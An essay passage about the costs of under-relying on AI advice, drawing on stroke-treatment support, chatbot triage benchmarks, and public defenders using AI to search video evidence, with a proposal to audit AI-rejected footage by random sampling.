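Under-reliance does little harm if people who reject good advice then consult a specialist, but a great deal if no specialist is available. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested support for doctors deciding how to treat strokes. With the AI's help, non-specialists' share of correct treatment decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6%. If a warning led them to ignore the AI in a fifth of cases, and the benefit were spread evenly across cases, they would make about five more wrong decisions in every 100. Expert specialists gained little from the AI, so they would lose little by ignoring it.

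It is also hard to be cautious about medical advice in general, because doubting an answer is sometimes more dangerous than trusting it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients on whether and when to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

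*CARE-Bench* also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because test formats can create apparent failures. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found cases in which a model chose the wrong multiple-choice option but gave free-text advice that two AI judges considered correct. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes might lead users to ignore good advice to call an ambulance as well as bad advice to wait.

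A better rule for medicine would therefore depend on what the chatbot recommends. If it tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, the system should make that advice hard to accept without a further check, because a mistake could do great harm. A warning about AI errors has almost no good use when the chatbot tells them to call an ambulance. It still shouldn't recommend an ambulance every time, because needless calls use up care that other patients need.

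In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders, who are state-funded lawyers for people who can't afford their own, describe a similar problem. A case that once had a single dash-cam recording may now have twelve streams of footage. An AI can search them, but it might miss the scene that would clear a client. Watching all the footage to check would take the hours that the AI was supposed to save, and public funding doesn't pay for those hours.

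Here, refusing to rely on the AI could mean nobody watches most of the footage. An office could quickly watch every clip the AI selects, then watch a random sample of the footage it rejects. If the AI had missed something important in 5% of the rejected hours, a sample of 20 hours would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. That isn't enough to reassure a particular client, but if the office pooled its samples across many cases, it would soon learn how much it could trust the search.
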